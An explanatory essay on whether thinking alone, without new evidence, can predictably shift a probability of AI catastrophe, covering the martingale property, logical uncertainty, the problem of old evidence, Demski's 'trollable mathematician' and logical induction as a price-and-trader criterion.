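# Can thinking harder, without new evidence, predictably change a probability of AI catastrophe?

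## What would it mean for thinking alone to move a probability?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are often probabilities. A researcher may put a 10% chance on AI killing everyone within a decade, or an even chance on machines matching human experts at most work by 2035. Philosophers use the word *credence* for the probability that a person or program gives to a claim. A credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe is informally called *p(doom)*. A forecaster's *timelines* are a probability distribution over the date when AI will reach some defined level.

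People often revise their probability of AI catastrophe because something happened, such as a company releasing a new model or a test giving an alarming result. But they also revise it after only thinking, when they go back over an old argument or notice that two of their own estimates are inconsistent. If a forecaster can foresee such a revision, it seems they might as well make it now. Probability theory has a well-known rule about foreseeable revisions, but the rule describes an idealised reasoner who needs no time to think.

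A p(doom) means little unless the person giving it names the event and the date. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gives a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, and experts who give an "AI-related catastrophe" a 0.3% chance by 2030 or 2% by 2050. Some of that gap is disagreement, and some may come from the different events and dates. Harford suspects that people make up a number because keeping every consideration in mind is too hard. If he is even partly right, more thought should be able to change the number.

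### The martingale property

Take a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that a reasoner may or may not observe. H can be true along with E or without it, so:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

Here P(H | E) is the reasoner's credence in H after seeing E, and P(H | not-E) is the credence after failing to see it. The second line is therefore an average of the possible later credences, each weighted by its probability, and it equals the current credence. Probability theorists call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game. The *martingale property* is the requirement that today's credence equal today's expectation of any later credence.

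*Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives this derivation, and many writers on AI risk know the rule by that name. The essay's main example is a 1631 book by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Spee described a procedure in which a prisoner's fear and calm both counted as proof of guilt. If both outcomes would raise the judge's credence in guilt, that credence was too low before anyone looked at the prisoner. The same applies to someone who would raise p(doom) if a model failed an honesty test, and would also raise it if the model passed, because they would conclude that the passing model must be hiding something.

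The martingale property rules out an *anticipated update*, meaning a change whose expected value, by the reasoner's own probabilities, is not zero. It still allows the reasoner to predict the *direction* of a change. Suppose a voter is 99% confident that a candidate won yesterday's election and is about to read the result in the newspaper. There is a 99% chance, by the voter's own estimate, that this confidence will rise one point, to 100%, and a 1% chance that it will fall 99 points, to zero. The average change is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0, so the voter can foresee the likely direction and still has no reason to change the probability before reading the paper. People often misremember the property as a ban on predicting direction, and the mistake appears in technical work too. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which tests the beliefs of AI agents,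 describes the property as an inability to predict the direction of the next update, although its test concerns averages.

A p(doom) can also move in a foreseeable direction. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2050, a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2060 if it does, and no chance of catastrophe otherwise. Their p(doom) is 8%. There is an 80% chance that the AI arrives and their p(doom) rises to 10%, and a 20% chance that it doesn't and their p(doom) falls to zero. The forecaster should expect to become more worried, while still thinking that catastrophe probably won't happen.

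Someone can consistently give only a limited chance to becoming much more worried. If today's credence is c and there is a chance q that it will later be at least x times c, then the average later credence is at least q × x × c, because credences cannot go below zero. That average has to equal c, so q can be at most 1/x. The same argument works if the credence is frozen the first time it reaches x times c, so the bound also covers the chance that it *ever* gets that high, even if it later falls back. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. Someone at 1% on an AI catastrophe by 2050 can therefore give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%. Someone at 0.01% who gives a one-in-twenty chance to someday being at 1% is already inconsistent, since the bound there is one in a hundred.

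The bound on rises doesn't limit falls in the same way. A person at 10% can, without contradiction, expect a 60% chance of halving to 5%, as long as the other 40% leads to 17.5%. Near certainty, though, the bound limits falls too, because it also applies to the probability of survival. A person who is 99% sure of doom gives survival 1%, and so can allow at most a 10% chance of ever giving it 10%.

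### Coins and digits

The changes discussed so far came from evidence. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses an example to distinguish uncertainty that evidence can resolve from uncertainty that thinking can resolve. A computer has an input wire and an output wire, and we know which algorithm it runs. We might be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, or because we haven't had time to work through the program, which might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even.

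Thinking cannot reveal how the coin landed, so somebody has to look. This is *empirical uncertainty*, and Bayes' theorem is the standard tool for it. Uncertainty about the digit is *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from things already known. Garrabrant and colleagues write that in such cases "reasoning in isolation can and should change our beliefs".

In standard probability theory, thinking alone cannot move a probability. Let D be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose D is true. Then D follows from the rules of arithmetic, so it holds in every possible case where 1+1=2 holds, which means that 1+1=2 implies D. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A perfect Bayesian, meaning a reasoner whose credences obey all these laws, must therefore be at least as sure of D as of 1+1=2. If D is false, the same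 reasoning shows that a perfect Bayesian must be certain it is false. Either way, the laws rule out a credence of 10%, which is the sensible one for anyone who has not done the calculation.

Under this idealisation, called *logical omniscience*, the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer observe in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) that the dominant theories of rational choice still rely on this assumption, and call it unrealistic for bets on remote digits of π or for planning problems too large to compute.

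The classic argument for obeying the laws of probability doesn't help here. According to that argument, a person who breaks them will accept a set of bets that lose money however things turn out, known as a Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, point out how little the bookmaker needs: one logical fact that the customer hasn't worked out. By that standard everyone who cannot recite π is irrational. (Their own proposal, the logical inductor, weakens the standard.)

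### Pure reflection

Schwarz argues in *Logical omniscience* that, in the hard cases, a person who falls short of omniscience isn't missing information. He imagines making a chess move that allows checkmate in two. A friend could explain the blunder step by step, starting with where the opponent's bishop can go, without telling him anything new. Schwarz makes the same point about explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number 10a + b equals 9a + (a + b), and 9a is always divisible by 3, so the number is divisible by 3 exactly when a + b is. According to Schwarz, his daughter already knew everything in the explanation but lacked access to it in a usable form.

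*Pure reflection* is thinking that changes a credence without any new observation of the outside world. A chess player does this when she realizes, before touching the piece, that her planned move would allow checkmate. If a friend explains the problem to her, the case is mixed, because she also observes that the friend thinks the move is bad. Most people meet the arguments about AI risk in this mixed way, through somebody else's essay. Learning that a careful person finds an argument convincing is ordinary evidence, while following the steps and finding that they hold is reflection.

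An AI forecast contains both kinds of uncertainty. How much computing power companies will buy by 2030 is an empirical question. Whether an argument that advanced AI systems would seek power is flawed is, at least in part, a logical question. Sometimes the logical part is just arithmetic. A forecaster may put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2060 at 5%, and on another day give a 60% chance that advanced AI arrives in time and a 30% chance of catastrophe if it does. The last two figures imply 18%, not 5%. The forecaster can notice this inconsistency without new evidence, but noticing it does not settle which of the three numbers should change.

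Even learning from an experiment requires some logical reasoning. To update on a lab test in which a model deceived its testers, a forecaster needs to know how likely that result would be if AI systems were easy to make safe, and how likely if they were hard to make safe. The LessWrong forum's entry on *logical uncertainty* explains that assessing evidence against a hypothesis requires knowing what the hypothesis implies, and that real reasoners have worked out only some of those implications. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an extreme case in which an agent is certain of a complete mathematical description of its universe but still unsure of most of what follows from it. Similarly, an engineer with a copy of every number inside a language model may still be unsure what the model will do.

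### Predictable to whom?

An anticipated update is one that the reasoner can foresee. Other people may foresee a change that the reasoner can't, because they know more. Whoever printed the newspaper knows which way the voter's credence will move, and a mathematician who has computed the 87,653rd digit knows which way everyone else's credence about it will move. This doesn't mean that the voter or anyone else has made a mistake. To show a fault in the reasoning, an outside observer has to predict the change from something the reasoner already had.

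The reasoner's current credence is the most convenient candidate for predicting how that credence will change. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* compares each change in an AI agent's belief with the belief held just before it. For a Bayesian, the slope of that relationship is zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise further, which is entrenchment, and a negative slope indicates over-reaction.

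Another test doesn't require predicting which way a credence will move. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) builds on a result by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin. The *movement* of a credence is the sum of its squared changes, and the *uncertainty* in a credence p is p × (1 − p). For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The voter meets this condition, because the expected squared change on opening the newspaper is 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99², or 0.0099, which equals the uncertainty in a credence of 99%. A forecaster who swings between 20% and 30% every week adds 0.01 of movement with each swing. After eight round trips from 20%, the total is 0.16, which equals all the uncertainty in the original credence, yet the uncertainty has not fallen. A single history like this proves little, since the equality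 holds only on average, but a consistent excess of movement across many forecasters would show that they are not updating as Bayesians. Careless reporting can also produce an excess, because random errors in the stated numbers count as movement.

Kwa, in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, applies the same reasoning to p(doom). A credence that starts at 50% and moves in one-point steps takes 2,500 steps on average to reach 0 or 100%, or 100 steps if it moves five points at a time. One commenter noticed that their own p(doom) often moved by five points within one to three weeks, and calculated that this was too much movement for a question that ten years of evidence would settle. The commenter guessed that the swings were "mainly due to logical uncertainty and not empirical uncertainty".

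It may not be fair to hold the commenter to that budget, because the proof of the martingale property doesn't cover learning by thinking. The proof assumes that the reasoner's credence after seeing E will be P(H | E). A logically omniscient reasoner has already worked out that number, but anyone else may see E, think about it for a while and reach a different one. If E is itself the result of a calculation, a logically omniscient reasoner gives it a probability of 0 or 1 beforehand, so thinking never changes the reasoner's probabilities and the property holds trivially.

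People apply the rule to that case anyway. *Your Future Self's Credences Should Be Unpredictable to You* quotes Yudkowsky's reaction to hearing that a set of exercises would teach him something. He can see how he would update after doing them, so he decides to "make that update now without the homework". One reader objected that nobody becomes omniscient by resolving to believe whatever an omniscient later self would believe. That is true, but a reasoner can sometimes satisfy the martingale property without being omniscient. A person about to compute a digit of π knows that their credence in a 7 will end at 0 or 100%, but not which, and can stay at 10% without expecting any change on average. It is less clear that a reasoner who isn't omniscient has to satisfy the property. Suppose someone's p(doom) is 5%, and they expect that a month of honest thought, without new evidence, would leave them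 on average at 15%. No theorem whose assumptions they meet rules this out. Is there still something wrong with staying at 5%?

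## What goes wrong if each newly proved fact is treated as evidence?

The simplest way to extend the martingale property to thinking is to let a reasoner be unsure of theorems and treat each new proof as an observation. After proving a theorem T, the reasoner changes its credence in any claim H to P(H | T). The derivation of the martingale property then works with T in place of E. Someone who expects a month of thought to raise their probability of AI catastrophe from 5% to 15% on average would therefore be contradicting their own probabilities. However, this approach has a flaw.

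### Probabilities that change with thought

I. J. Good later called probabilities that change through thinking alone "evolving" at first, and then "dynamic". One of his examples was computer chess. A chess program has the rules and the position, so it needs no more facts about the outside world, but its probability that White will win changes as it searches further ahead.

In a 1967 paper on the difficulties of personal probability, the statistician L. J. Savage, whose axioms are the best-known case for the theory, imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To follow the theory fully, that person must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox but could not prove it.

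Ian Hacking replied the same year with a more forgiving standard, under which something is possible for a person unless they know it to be false. Someone who hasn't computed the digit can give a 7 a credence of 10%, since nothing they know makes any of the resulting bets a sure loss. Hacking also pointed out that obeying the laws of probability at each moment doesn't require anyone to update by conditioning on what they learn. His proposal allows for ignorance of logic but gives little guidance on how credences should change when that ignorance ends.

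### Old evidence

The question became pressing because of an example from physics. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, pointed out that scientists often support a new theory with facts that everyone already knew. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity on the grounds that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had established more than half a century before. Other physicists found the argument very strong. But Bayes' theorem gives:

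P(theory | anomaly) = P(theory) × P(anomaly | theory) / P(anomaly)

By 1915 physicists were sure of the anomaly, so P(anomaly) and P(anomaly | theory) were both 1. Bayes' theorem then gives P(theory | anomaly) = P(theory), so the anomaly doesn't support the theory. This is called the *problem of old evidence*.

One defence is to use the credence that physicists would have had in the anomaly if they hadn't known about it. Glymour doubted that any such number exists. Leverrier computed the anomaly in the mid-nineteenth century, and Newcomb got a substantially higher figure around 1890. Both had cut off an infinite series without proving that it converged, so the whole anomaly might have been a mathematical error. Doolittle removed that doubt only in 1912, using a different method. Belief in the anomaly had grown gradually, and partly through calculation, so there is no single earlier credence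 to use.

A second defence is that physicists learned in 1915 that the new theory *implies* the anomaly. Glymour accepted that this was "in a sense" correct, but he doubted that implication alone is the connection that matters. He thought that once we understand the real connection, degrees of belief will add little.

In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber turned the second defence into a formal proposal in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*. He first considered evolving probability, understood as a rule that whoever learns that h implies e must set P(e | h) to 1 and then restore consistency. But the rule doesn't specify how to restore it. Suppose a reasoner gives h a credence of 40% and "h and e" a credence of 30%. Once the reasoner learns that h implies e, these two figures have to match, but the reasoner can lower the first to 30%, raise the second to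 40% or move both to 50%. The forecaster whose 5%, 60% and 30% didn't fit together was in the same position. The rule also doesn't help in Einstein's case, because anyone already certain of the anomaly has P(e | h) at 1 and so has nothing to change.

Garber therefore preferred ordinary conditioning, with "h implies e" as the thing learned. To allow this without assuming logical omniscience, he replaced the universal reasoning machine with what he called a "hand-held calculator". For a given problem, the scientist lists only the claims at issue, such as h, e and "h implies e", and treats each as a unit with no inner structure. Within this system "h implies e" could be true or false, so a credence of 40% in it doesn't lead to a sure loss. To make "h implies e" behave like an implication, Garber required the scientist to give no credence to h and "h implies e" both being true while e is false.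 He proved that the scientist is still almost completely free to choose a credence in "h implies e".

In his numerical example, a scientist is certain of e and gives 40% to h, 40% to "h implies e" and 30% to both being true. If the scientist proves the implication, the probability of h rises to 0.3/0.4, or 75%. If it turns out that h does not imply e, the probability of h falls to (0.4 − 0.3)/0.6, or about 17%. The expected probability is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 16.7% = 40%, the same as at the start. So for this reasoner, the martingale property applies to learning by thinking as well as to learning from observation.

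The direction of the change depends entirely on the 30%. If the scientist had given 10% to both being true, learning the implication would have *lowered* h from 40% to 25%. Garber showed that suitable credences exist, but admitted he hadn't shown that Einstein or any other scientist had them. Howson's *Putting on the Garber Style?* argues that no approach of this kind can solve the old-evidence problem. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that two later versions, by Hartmann and Fitelson and by Sprenger, are either unsound or poorly motivated. These disputes are mostly about whether the proposal explains how evidence supports theories. Someone who only wants to know how thinking should move a credence can still use conditioning on proofs as a working rule, and ask how the credence changes as more facts are proved.

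### Trolling a mathematician

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski considers a reasoner whose credences a computer can calculate, and who conditions on each theorem once it is proved. Demski found that a "troll" can push this reasoner's credence in an unsettled claim as far up or down as the troll likes by showing it only true theorems.

Suppose the reasoner gives some unproved conjecture A a credence of 1/2. The troll has computed a remote digit of π and found that it is even. Call this fact B. The reasoner hasn't computed the digit, so it gives B 1/2 as well, and regards B as having nothing to do with A. There are four cases, each with a probability of 1/4:

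- A and B are both true
- A is true and B is false
- A is false and B is true
- A and B are both false

The troll now proves "A implies B". In logic, this sentence rules out only the second case. It is true whenever B is true, whether or not A is, so the troll isn't lying. The reasoner crosses out the second case, which leaves three. A is true in one of them, so the reasoner's credence in A drops to 1/3.

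The troll then computes another digit and proves that A implies the true statement about that digit too. Each theorem halves the odds on A, from 1:1 to 1:2, 1:4 and 1:8, so the credence falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9. After ten theorems, it is 1/1,025.

The reasoner can raise the probability of A just as easily. Let C be a false claim that the reasoner hasn't refuted, such as that some other digit is odd when it is even. "C implies A" is true because C is false. It rules out only the case where C is true and A is false, which doubles the odds on A. Six such statements, each about a different digit, would raise the reasoner's probability of A from 1/9 to 8/9.

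None of this bears on whether A is true. If the reasoner computes the first digit and learns B, it also rules out the case where A and B are both false. That leaves one case with A and one without, so A returns to 1/2. Proving all the Bs reverses all the changes these implications made to A's probability. If the reasoner had known B from the start, learning "A implies B" would not have changed that probability at all. A human mathematician who asked for the proof of "A implies B" would probably find B proved inside it and lose interest, but Demski's reasoner conditions only on the theorem it is shown.

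The example uses digits for convenience. In general, learning "A implies B" multiplies the odds on A by P(B | A), so the troll needs a provable B whose probability given A is at most 1/2. Such a B always exists. Suppose the reasoner's credences given A were above 1/2 for every provable sentence and below 1/2 for every refutable one. Then a program could sort provable sentences from refutable ones by calculating these credences, and it would give an answer for every sentence. Logicians proved long ago that no such program exists. So some of the credences must violate this condition, and the troll can search for them. The theorem in this form is due mainly to Scott Garrabrant.

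If A is eventually proved or refuted, the reasoner's credence in A ends up at 0 or 1, but before then the troll can make the reasoner almost certain of the wrong answer. If neither A nor its negation can ever be proved, the troll can keep the credence swinging forever.

### Foreseeable by the troll, not by the reasoner

The reasoner obeys the martingale property throughout. Before the first theorem, it gives "A implies B" a probability of 3/4. If it learns that the sentence is true, its probability for A falls to 1/3. If it learns that the sentence is false, then A is true and B isn't, so its probability for A rises to 1. The average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, which is the probability it started with, so it expects no change on average.

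The troll knows there was no such chance, because it offered the implication only after computing the digit and finding the claim about it true. After ten theorems the reasoner thinks, in effect, that all ten implications would hold automatically if A were false, but would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of all holding if A were true. This reasoning would be good if somebody had picked the ten digit claims blindly, but the troll picked true ones, so all ten implications were bound to hold whether or not A was true. A reasoner who took that into account would have stayed at 1/2.

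Demski credits an unnamed participant in a discussion with comparing the problem to drawing balls from a ball pit. Twenty blue balls are evidence that the pit is mostly blue if they were drawn at random, but weaker evidence if the person drawing them likes blue. The reasoner conditions on the theorem but wrongly ignores how it came to learn of the theorem. Demski wrote that he hadn't found a good way to make the reasoner take this into account.

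A reasoner that only conditions on theorems has no hypothesis about trolls, so even a very surprising run of theorems can't make it suspect one. If each theorem were a fair test, then by Ville's bound a credence of 1/9 would have at most a one-in-eight chance of ever reaching 8/9. By the reasoner's own probabilities, the chance of its credence in A rising from 1/9 to 8/9 ten times, as a troll can make it do, is less than one in a billion.

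In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, Demski shows that learning to predict the troll doesn't protect a closely related reasoner, one that conditions on the fact that a theorem is provable. The troll doesn't need to search for damaging theorems. It can go through all theorems in a fixed and simple order, using each in turn as B. In total, this multiplies the odds on A by the reasoner's probability, given A, that all the theorems hold. For this kind of reasoner that probability has to be zero, even if the reasoner has far more computing power than the troll. A reasoner is safe only if it has the theorems before the troll gets to them.

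Demski was mainly worried about reasoners working alone. They also have to prove things in some order, and he was concerned that an unlucky order would have the same effect as a troll, so that mathematicians might be "trolling themselves". The Banach–Tarski paradox illustrates how this could happen without anyone intending it. It is a theorem, proved using the axiom of choice, that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Many people trust the axiom a little less after learning this, which seems reasonable. But a student who learned the axiom's strange consequences before its useful ones would trust it too little for a while.

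### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat later found a set of starting credences, described in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, that resists trolling while still changing only by conditioning. The reasoner gives every sentence a fixed weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It imagines that nature announces truths one at a time, drawing sentences at random according to these weights and skipping any that contradict earlier ones by the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". The reasoner's credence in A is the probability that A will ever be announced. When it sees a proof of a theorem, it conditions on nature having announced that theorem at that point.

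However many implications the troll has proved, nature could still announce A or "not A" next. So the credence in A can't fall below A's weight or rise above 1 minus the weight of "not A". If both weights are 5%, the credence stays between 5% and 95% until someone proves or disproves A.

In a toy version, the credence in A moves much less. Give A and "not A" weights of 5% each, give B and "not B" 1% each, and ignore all other sentences. After the troll proves "A implies B", drawing "not B" would rule out A, just as drawing "not A" would. Drawing B would leave A at 1/2. The credence in A is therefore (5 + 1 × ½) / 12, or about 46%, compared with 33% for the ordinary reasoner. Ten implications with ten such Bs bring it to about 26%, compared with less than 0.1% for the ordinary reasoner. The troll can use more Bs, but the weights can't add up to more than 1, so the later Bs must have very little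 weight.

The credences also converge as proofs accumulate, even for claims that nobody can ever prove or refute. The values they converge to depend only on which sentences are eventually proved, not on the order of the proofs.

However, this protection is weak for most claims. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn account of the result, pointed out that because the weights add up to 1, only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given size. For example, at most 50 claims can have weights that guarantee a credence between 1% and 99%. A troll could still move the credences of nearly all the others across almost the whole range. The choice of which claims to protect is also arbitrary, since many mathematical statements belong to infinite families of similar statements.

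A reasoner using Eisenstat's prior also never learns that it is being trolled. After a thousand suspiciously similar implications, it still predicts the next announcement from the original weights. It does take account of how it hears about theorems, but its theory of that process is fixed. Another commenter called this way of avoiding the problem "a bit cheaty", which seems fair. Demski still regarded logical induction as the better treatment of logical uncertainty. Logical induction also resists trolling, but it doesn't update by conditioning.

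### Arguments chosen by an advocate

The same problem arises outside mathematics when a lawyer, a campaigner or the writer of an essay on AI risk chooses which true things to mention. Suppose ten considerations bear on a question, and each has a 60% chance of favouring a given answer if that answer is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. A listener initially gives the answer a probability of 50%. An advocate then presents three of the ten considerations, all sound and all in favour of the answer.

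A listener who starts at 50% and treats the advocate's three considerations as a random sample multiplies the odds by 1.5 three times and ends up at 77%. But an advocate with ten considerations to choose from can find three good ones 99% of the time if the answer is right and 83% of the time if it is wrong. Learning that the advocate found three should therefore move the listener only to about 54%. About one time in eleven, the advocate can't find three, and the listener should then drop to about 7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two results average to the original 50%.

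The advocate can easily foresee that the listener will go to 77%, even though the listener doesn't foresee it and thinks each argument might have gone the other way. The listener still shouldn't ignore advocates, because a case that turns out weaker or stronger than one would expect from someone trying hard is informative.

Someone thinking alone can mislead themselves by choosing which reasons to look for. A person who spends a month looking for reasons to believe something will usually find some, and will become too confident if they treat each one as though they had come across it by chance. A friend who knew what the person was looking for could have predicted which way their probability would move.

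## What does logical induction rule out, and how far does the rule reach?

A reasoner that conditions on each new theorem can satisfy the martingale property by its own probabilities even when a simple outside program can predict how those probabilities will change. Garrabrant and colleagues propose a standard of rationality that treats the reasoner's credences as prices and requires that no fast program can make unlimited money by trading at them. A program that can predict a drift in prices can profit from it, so the requirement restricts predictable drift. How much drift it allows depends on what "fast" and "unlimited" mean.

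### Credences as prices

Every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts prices and must buy or sell shares at them. If a share in "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" costs 10 cents, the reasoner's credence in that sentence is 10%.

Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner as a person writing her credences in a large spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. Writing them down separates what she already believes from what she could work out. Most people know that 1+1 is even, but for a long sum of ones they have to count, and until they do, 50% is a sensible entry.

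Meanwhile, a *deductive process* gradually publishes theorems and never removes any, like a permanent database of machine-checked proofs. In the standard example, by day n it has published every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner can consult these theorems, but a good reasoner should assign sensible probabilities long before the proofs arrive.

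The *traders* are programs. On day n, a trader reads the prices up to and including that day's and places orders. It must be "fast", or *efficiently computable*, which means that the number of steps it takes to work out its strategy grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰. A trader gets more time every day, but not enough to run 2ⁿ steps on every day n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices. It can buy more and more as a price falls below 50 cents, but it can't switch abruptly from selling to buying.

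A trader can profit from inconsistent prices without an opinion about whether a sentence is true. Suppose a share in a sentence S costs 40 cents and a share in "it is not the case that not S" costs 45. The two shares must pay the same amount, so a trader can buy the first, sell the second and keep 5 cents without knowing what S means.

### Unlimited profit from limited risk

Most of a trader's shares may be in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted, so its holdings have no single correct value. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value them in every *plausible world*. A plausible world labels every sentence true or false, consistent with the theorems published so far under the logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the reasoner if, over all days and all plausible worlds, there is a fixed limit on how much it could lose but no limit on how much it could win.

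Suppose the reasoner prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has the most at risk on day 9, when it has spent $4.50 on shares that might still be worthless. From day 10 every share is worth $1, and the trader gains another 50 cents each day without end.

A trader can also profit from sentences that can never be proved or disproved. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but can't prove either A or B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the holdings are worth at least $10. If the reasoner keeps offering these prices, the trader can repeat the purchase indefinitely.

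A reasoner satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. To exploit the reasoner, a bookmaker now has to use a fast method, limit the risk and keep winning forever, so knowing a single logical fact that the reasoner hasn't worked out is no longer enough.

### How an algorithm can meet the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any deductive process, some algorithm meets the criterion. Their algorithm takes the traders' strategies as input before it sets each day's prices.

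With only one trader, the algorithm's prices can be found using an adjustment that raises the price of anything the trader would buy and lowers the price of anything it would sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make money in any world. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, which keeps its total gain below $1.

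Without continuity there might be no such prices. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader who buys it below 50 cents and sells it at any other price wants to trade at every price.

The algorithm merges all the efficient traders into one, working through a list of them and adding one more each day. One trader's losses could hide another's winnings, so the algorithm gives each trader a budget and scales down any order that might overspend it in some plausible world. The budget a trader needs isn't known in advance, so the algorithm includes a copy of each trader with a budget of $1, another with $2 and so on. It then divides the orders of the kth trader's copy with a budget of $b by 2 to the power k + b, so that all the copies together can lose at most $2. If any single trader could win without limit, the merged trader could too. But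 the algorithm sets prices so that the merged trader never makes as much as $1, which means no efficient trader exploits them.

Unlike conditioning, logical induction does not calculate a new credence from an old one and a piece of evidence. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede that how their algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". Its guarantees follow from what traders would gain if its credences violated them.

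### From 30 cents to 60

Suppose the reasoner keeps meeting questions of a recognisable kind, and gives each one a probability of 30% at first and 60% after more thought. A trader that can recognise these questions buys a share in each for 30 cents and later sells it for 60. Its total profit grows without limit as the questions continue, yet if it never holds more than one share at a time, it never risks more than 30 cents. A logical inductor therefore can't keep changing its probabilities this way forever.

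The trader makes both trades at the reasoner's own prices, so it doesn't have to wait for the question to be settled. This matters for questions about AI catastrophe, which may stay open for decades.

The criterion still lets up to half of a reasoner's 30% credences double. Suppose 70 of every 100 questions reach 60 cents and the other 30 turn out to be false. The trader makes $21 on the questions that rise and loses $9 on the rest, so it comes out ahead. If only 50 reach 60 cents, it makes $15, loses $15 and breaks even. This is Ville's bound again, since someone at 30% can give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 60%.

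Garrabrant and colleagues prove several theorems that make the restriction on drift precise. Write Pₙ(S) for the price of sentence S on day n. *Convergence* concerns one sentence at a time:

For every sentence S, Pₙ(S) approaches a limit as n grows.

Suppose the price of S never settled, and kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 forever. A trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents a share on each swing. The full proof has to limit this trader's risk. If it bought a share on every cheap day, it might collect 10 shares before the first rise, 100 before the second and 1,000 before the third. It would profit each time, but the amount at risk would grow without limit, so it wouldn't count as exploiting the reasoner. The trader in the proof therefore never holds more than one share. That trader would also make unlimited money from a troll's victim whose credence kept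 swinging forever.

Convergence still permits a single slow climb from 30 cents to 60. To rule out the same climb on one question after another, Garrabrant and colleagues prove *Preemptive Learning*. Take a list of sentences S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on that a fast program can write out, and look at the price of Sₙ on day n. Then:

lim inf Pₙ(Sₙ) = lim inf (highest Pₘ(Sₙ) over all days m ≥ n)

The limit inferior, or lim inf, is roughly the level that a series of numbers eventually stays above, give or take any small margin. The numbers on the right are the highest prices the sentences reach from day n onwards, and those on the left are the opening prices. So if every sentence on the list eventually reaches 60 cents, any shortfall of the opening prices below 60 cents must shrink to zero. A matching equation covers prices that always fall.

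The program that lists the sentences must be fast, even if checking them is slow. Suppose another program is very slow and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The nth sentence on the list is that the slow program outputs one of these three numbers when given n. Checking that sentence may take vastly longer than n days, but a logical inductor learns the pattern and eventually prices each new nth sentence close to $1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new conjectures after verifying enough of the old ones.

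*Recurring Unbiasedness* compares the prices with the truth. It covers lists of sentences that the axioms can all prove or refute. Let Tᵢ be 1 if Sᵢ is provable and 0 if it is refutable. Let wᵢ be a weight between 0 and 1 that picks out the questions of interest, for instance those that open at about 30 cents. A fast program must be able to work out the weights, though they may depend continuously on the prices, and they must add up to infinity. The average amount by which the reasoner overprices the selected questions, up to day n, is:

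[w₁ × (P₁(S₁) − T₁) + … + wₙ × (Pₙ(Sₙ) − Tₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

According to the theorem, this average has zero as a limit point, which means it comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again, and if it settles, it settles at zero. If 60% of the questions that opened at 30 cents turned out to be true in the long run, the average would settle at −0.3, so a logical inductor can't make that mistake forever.

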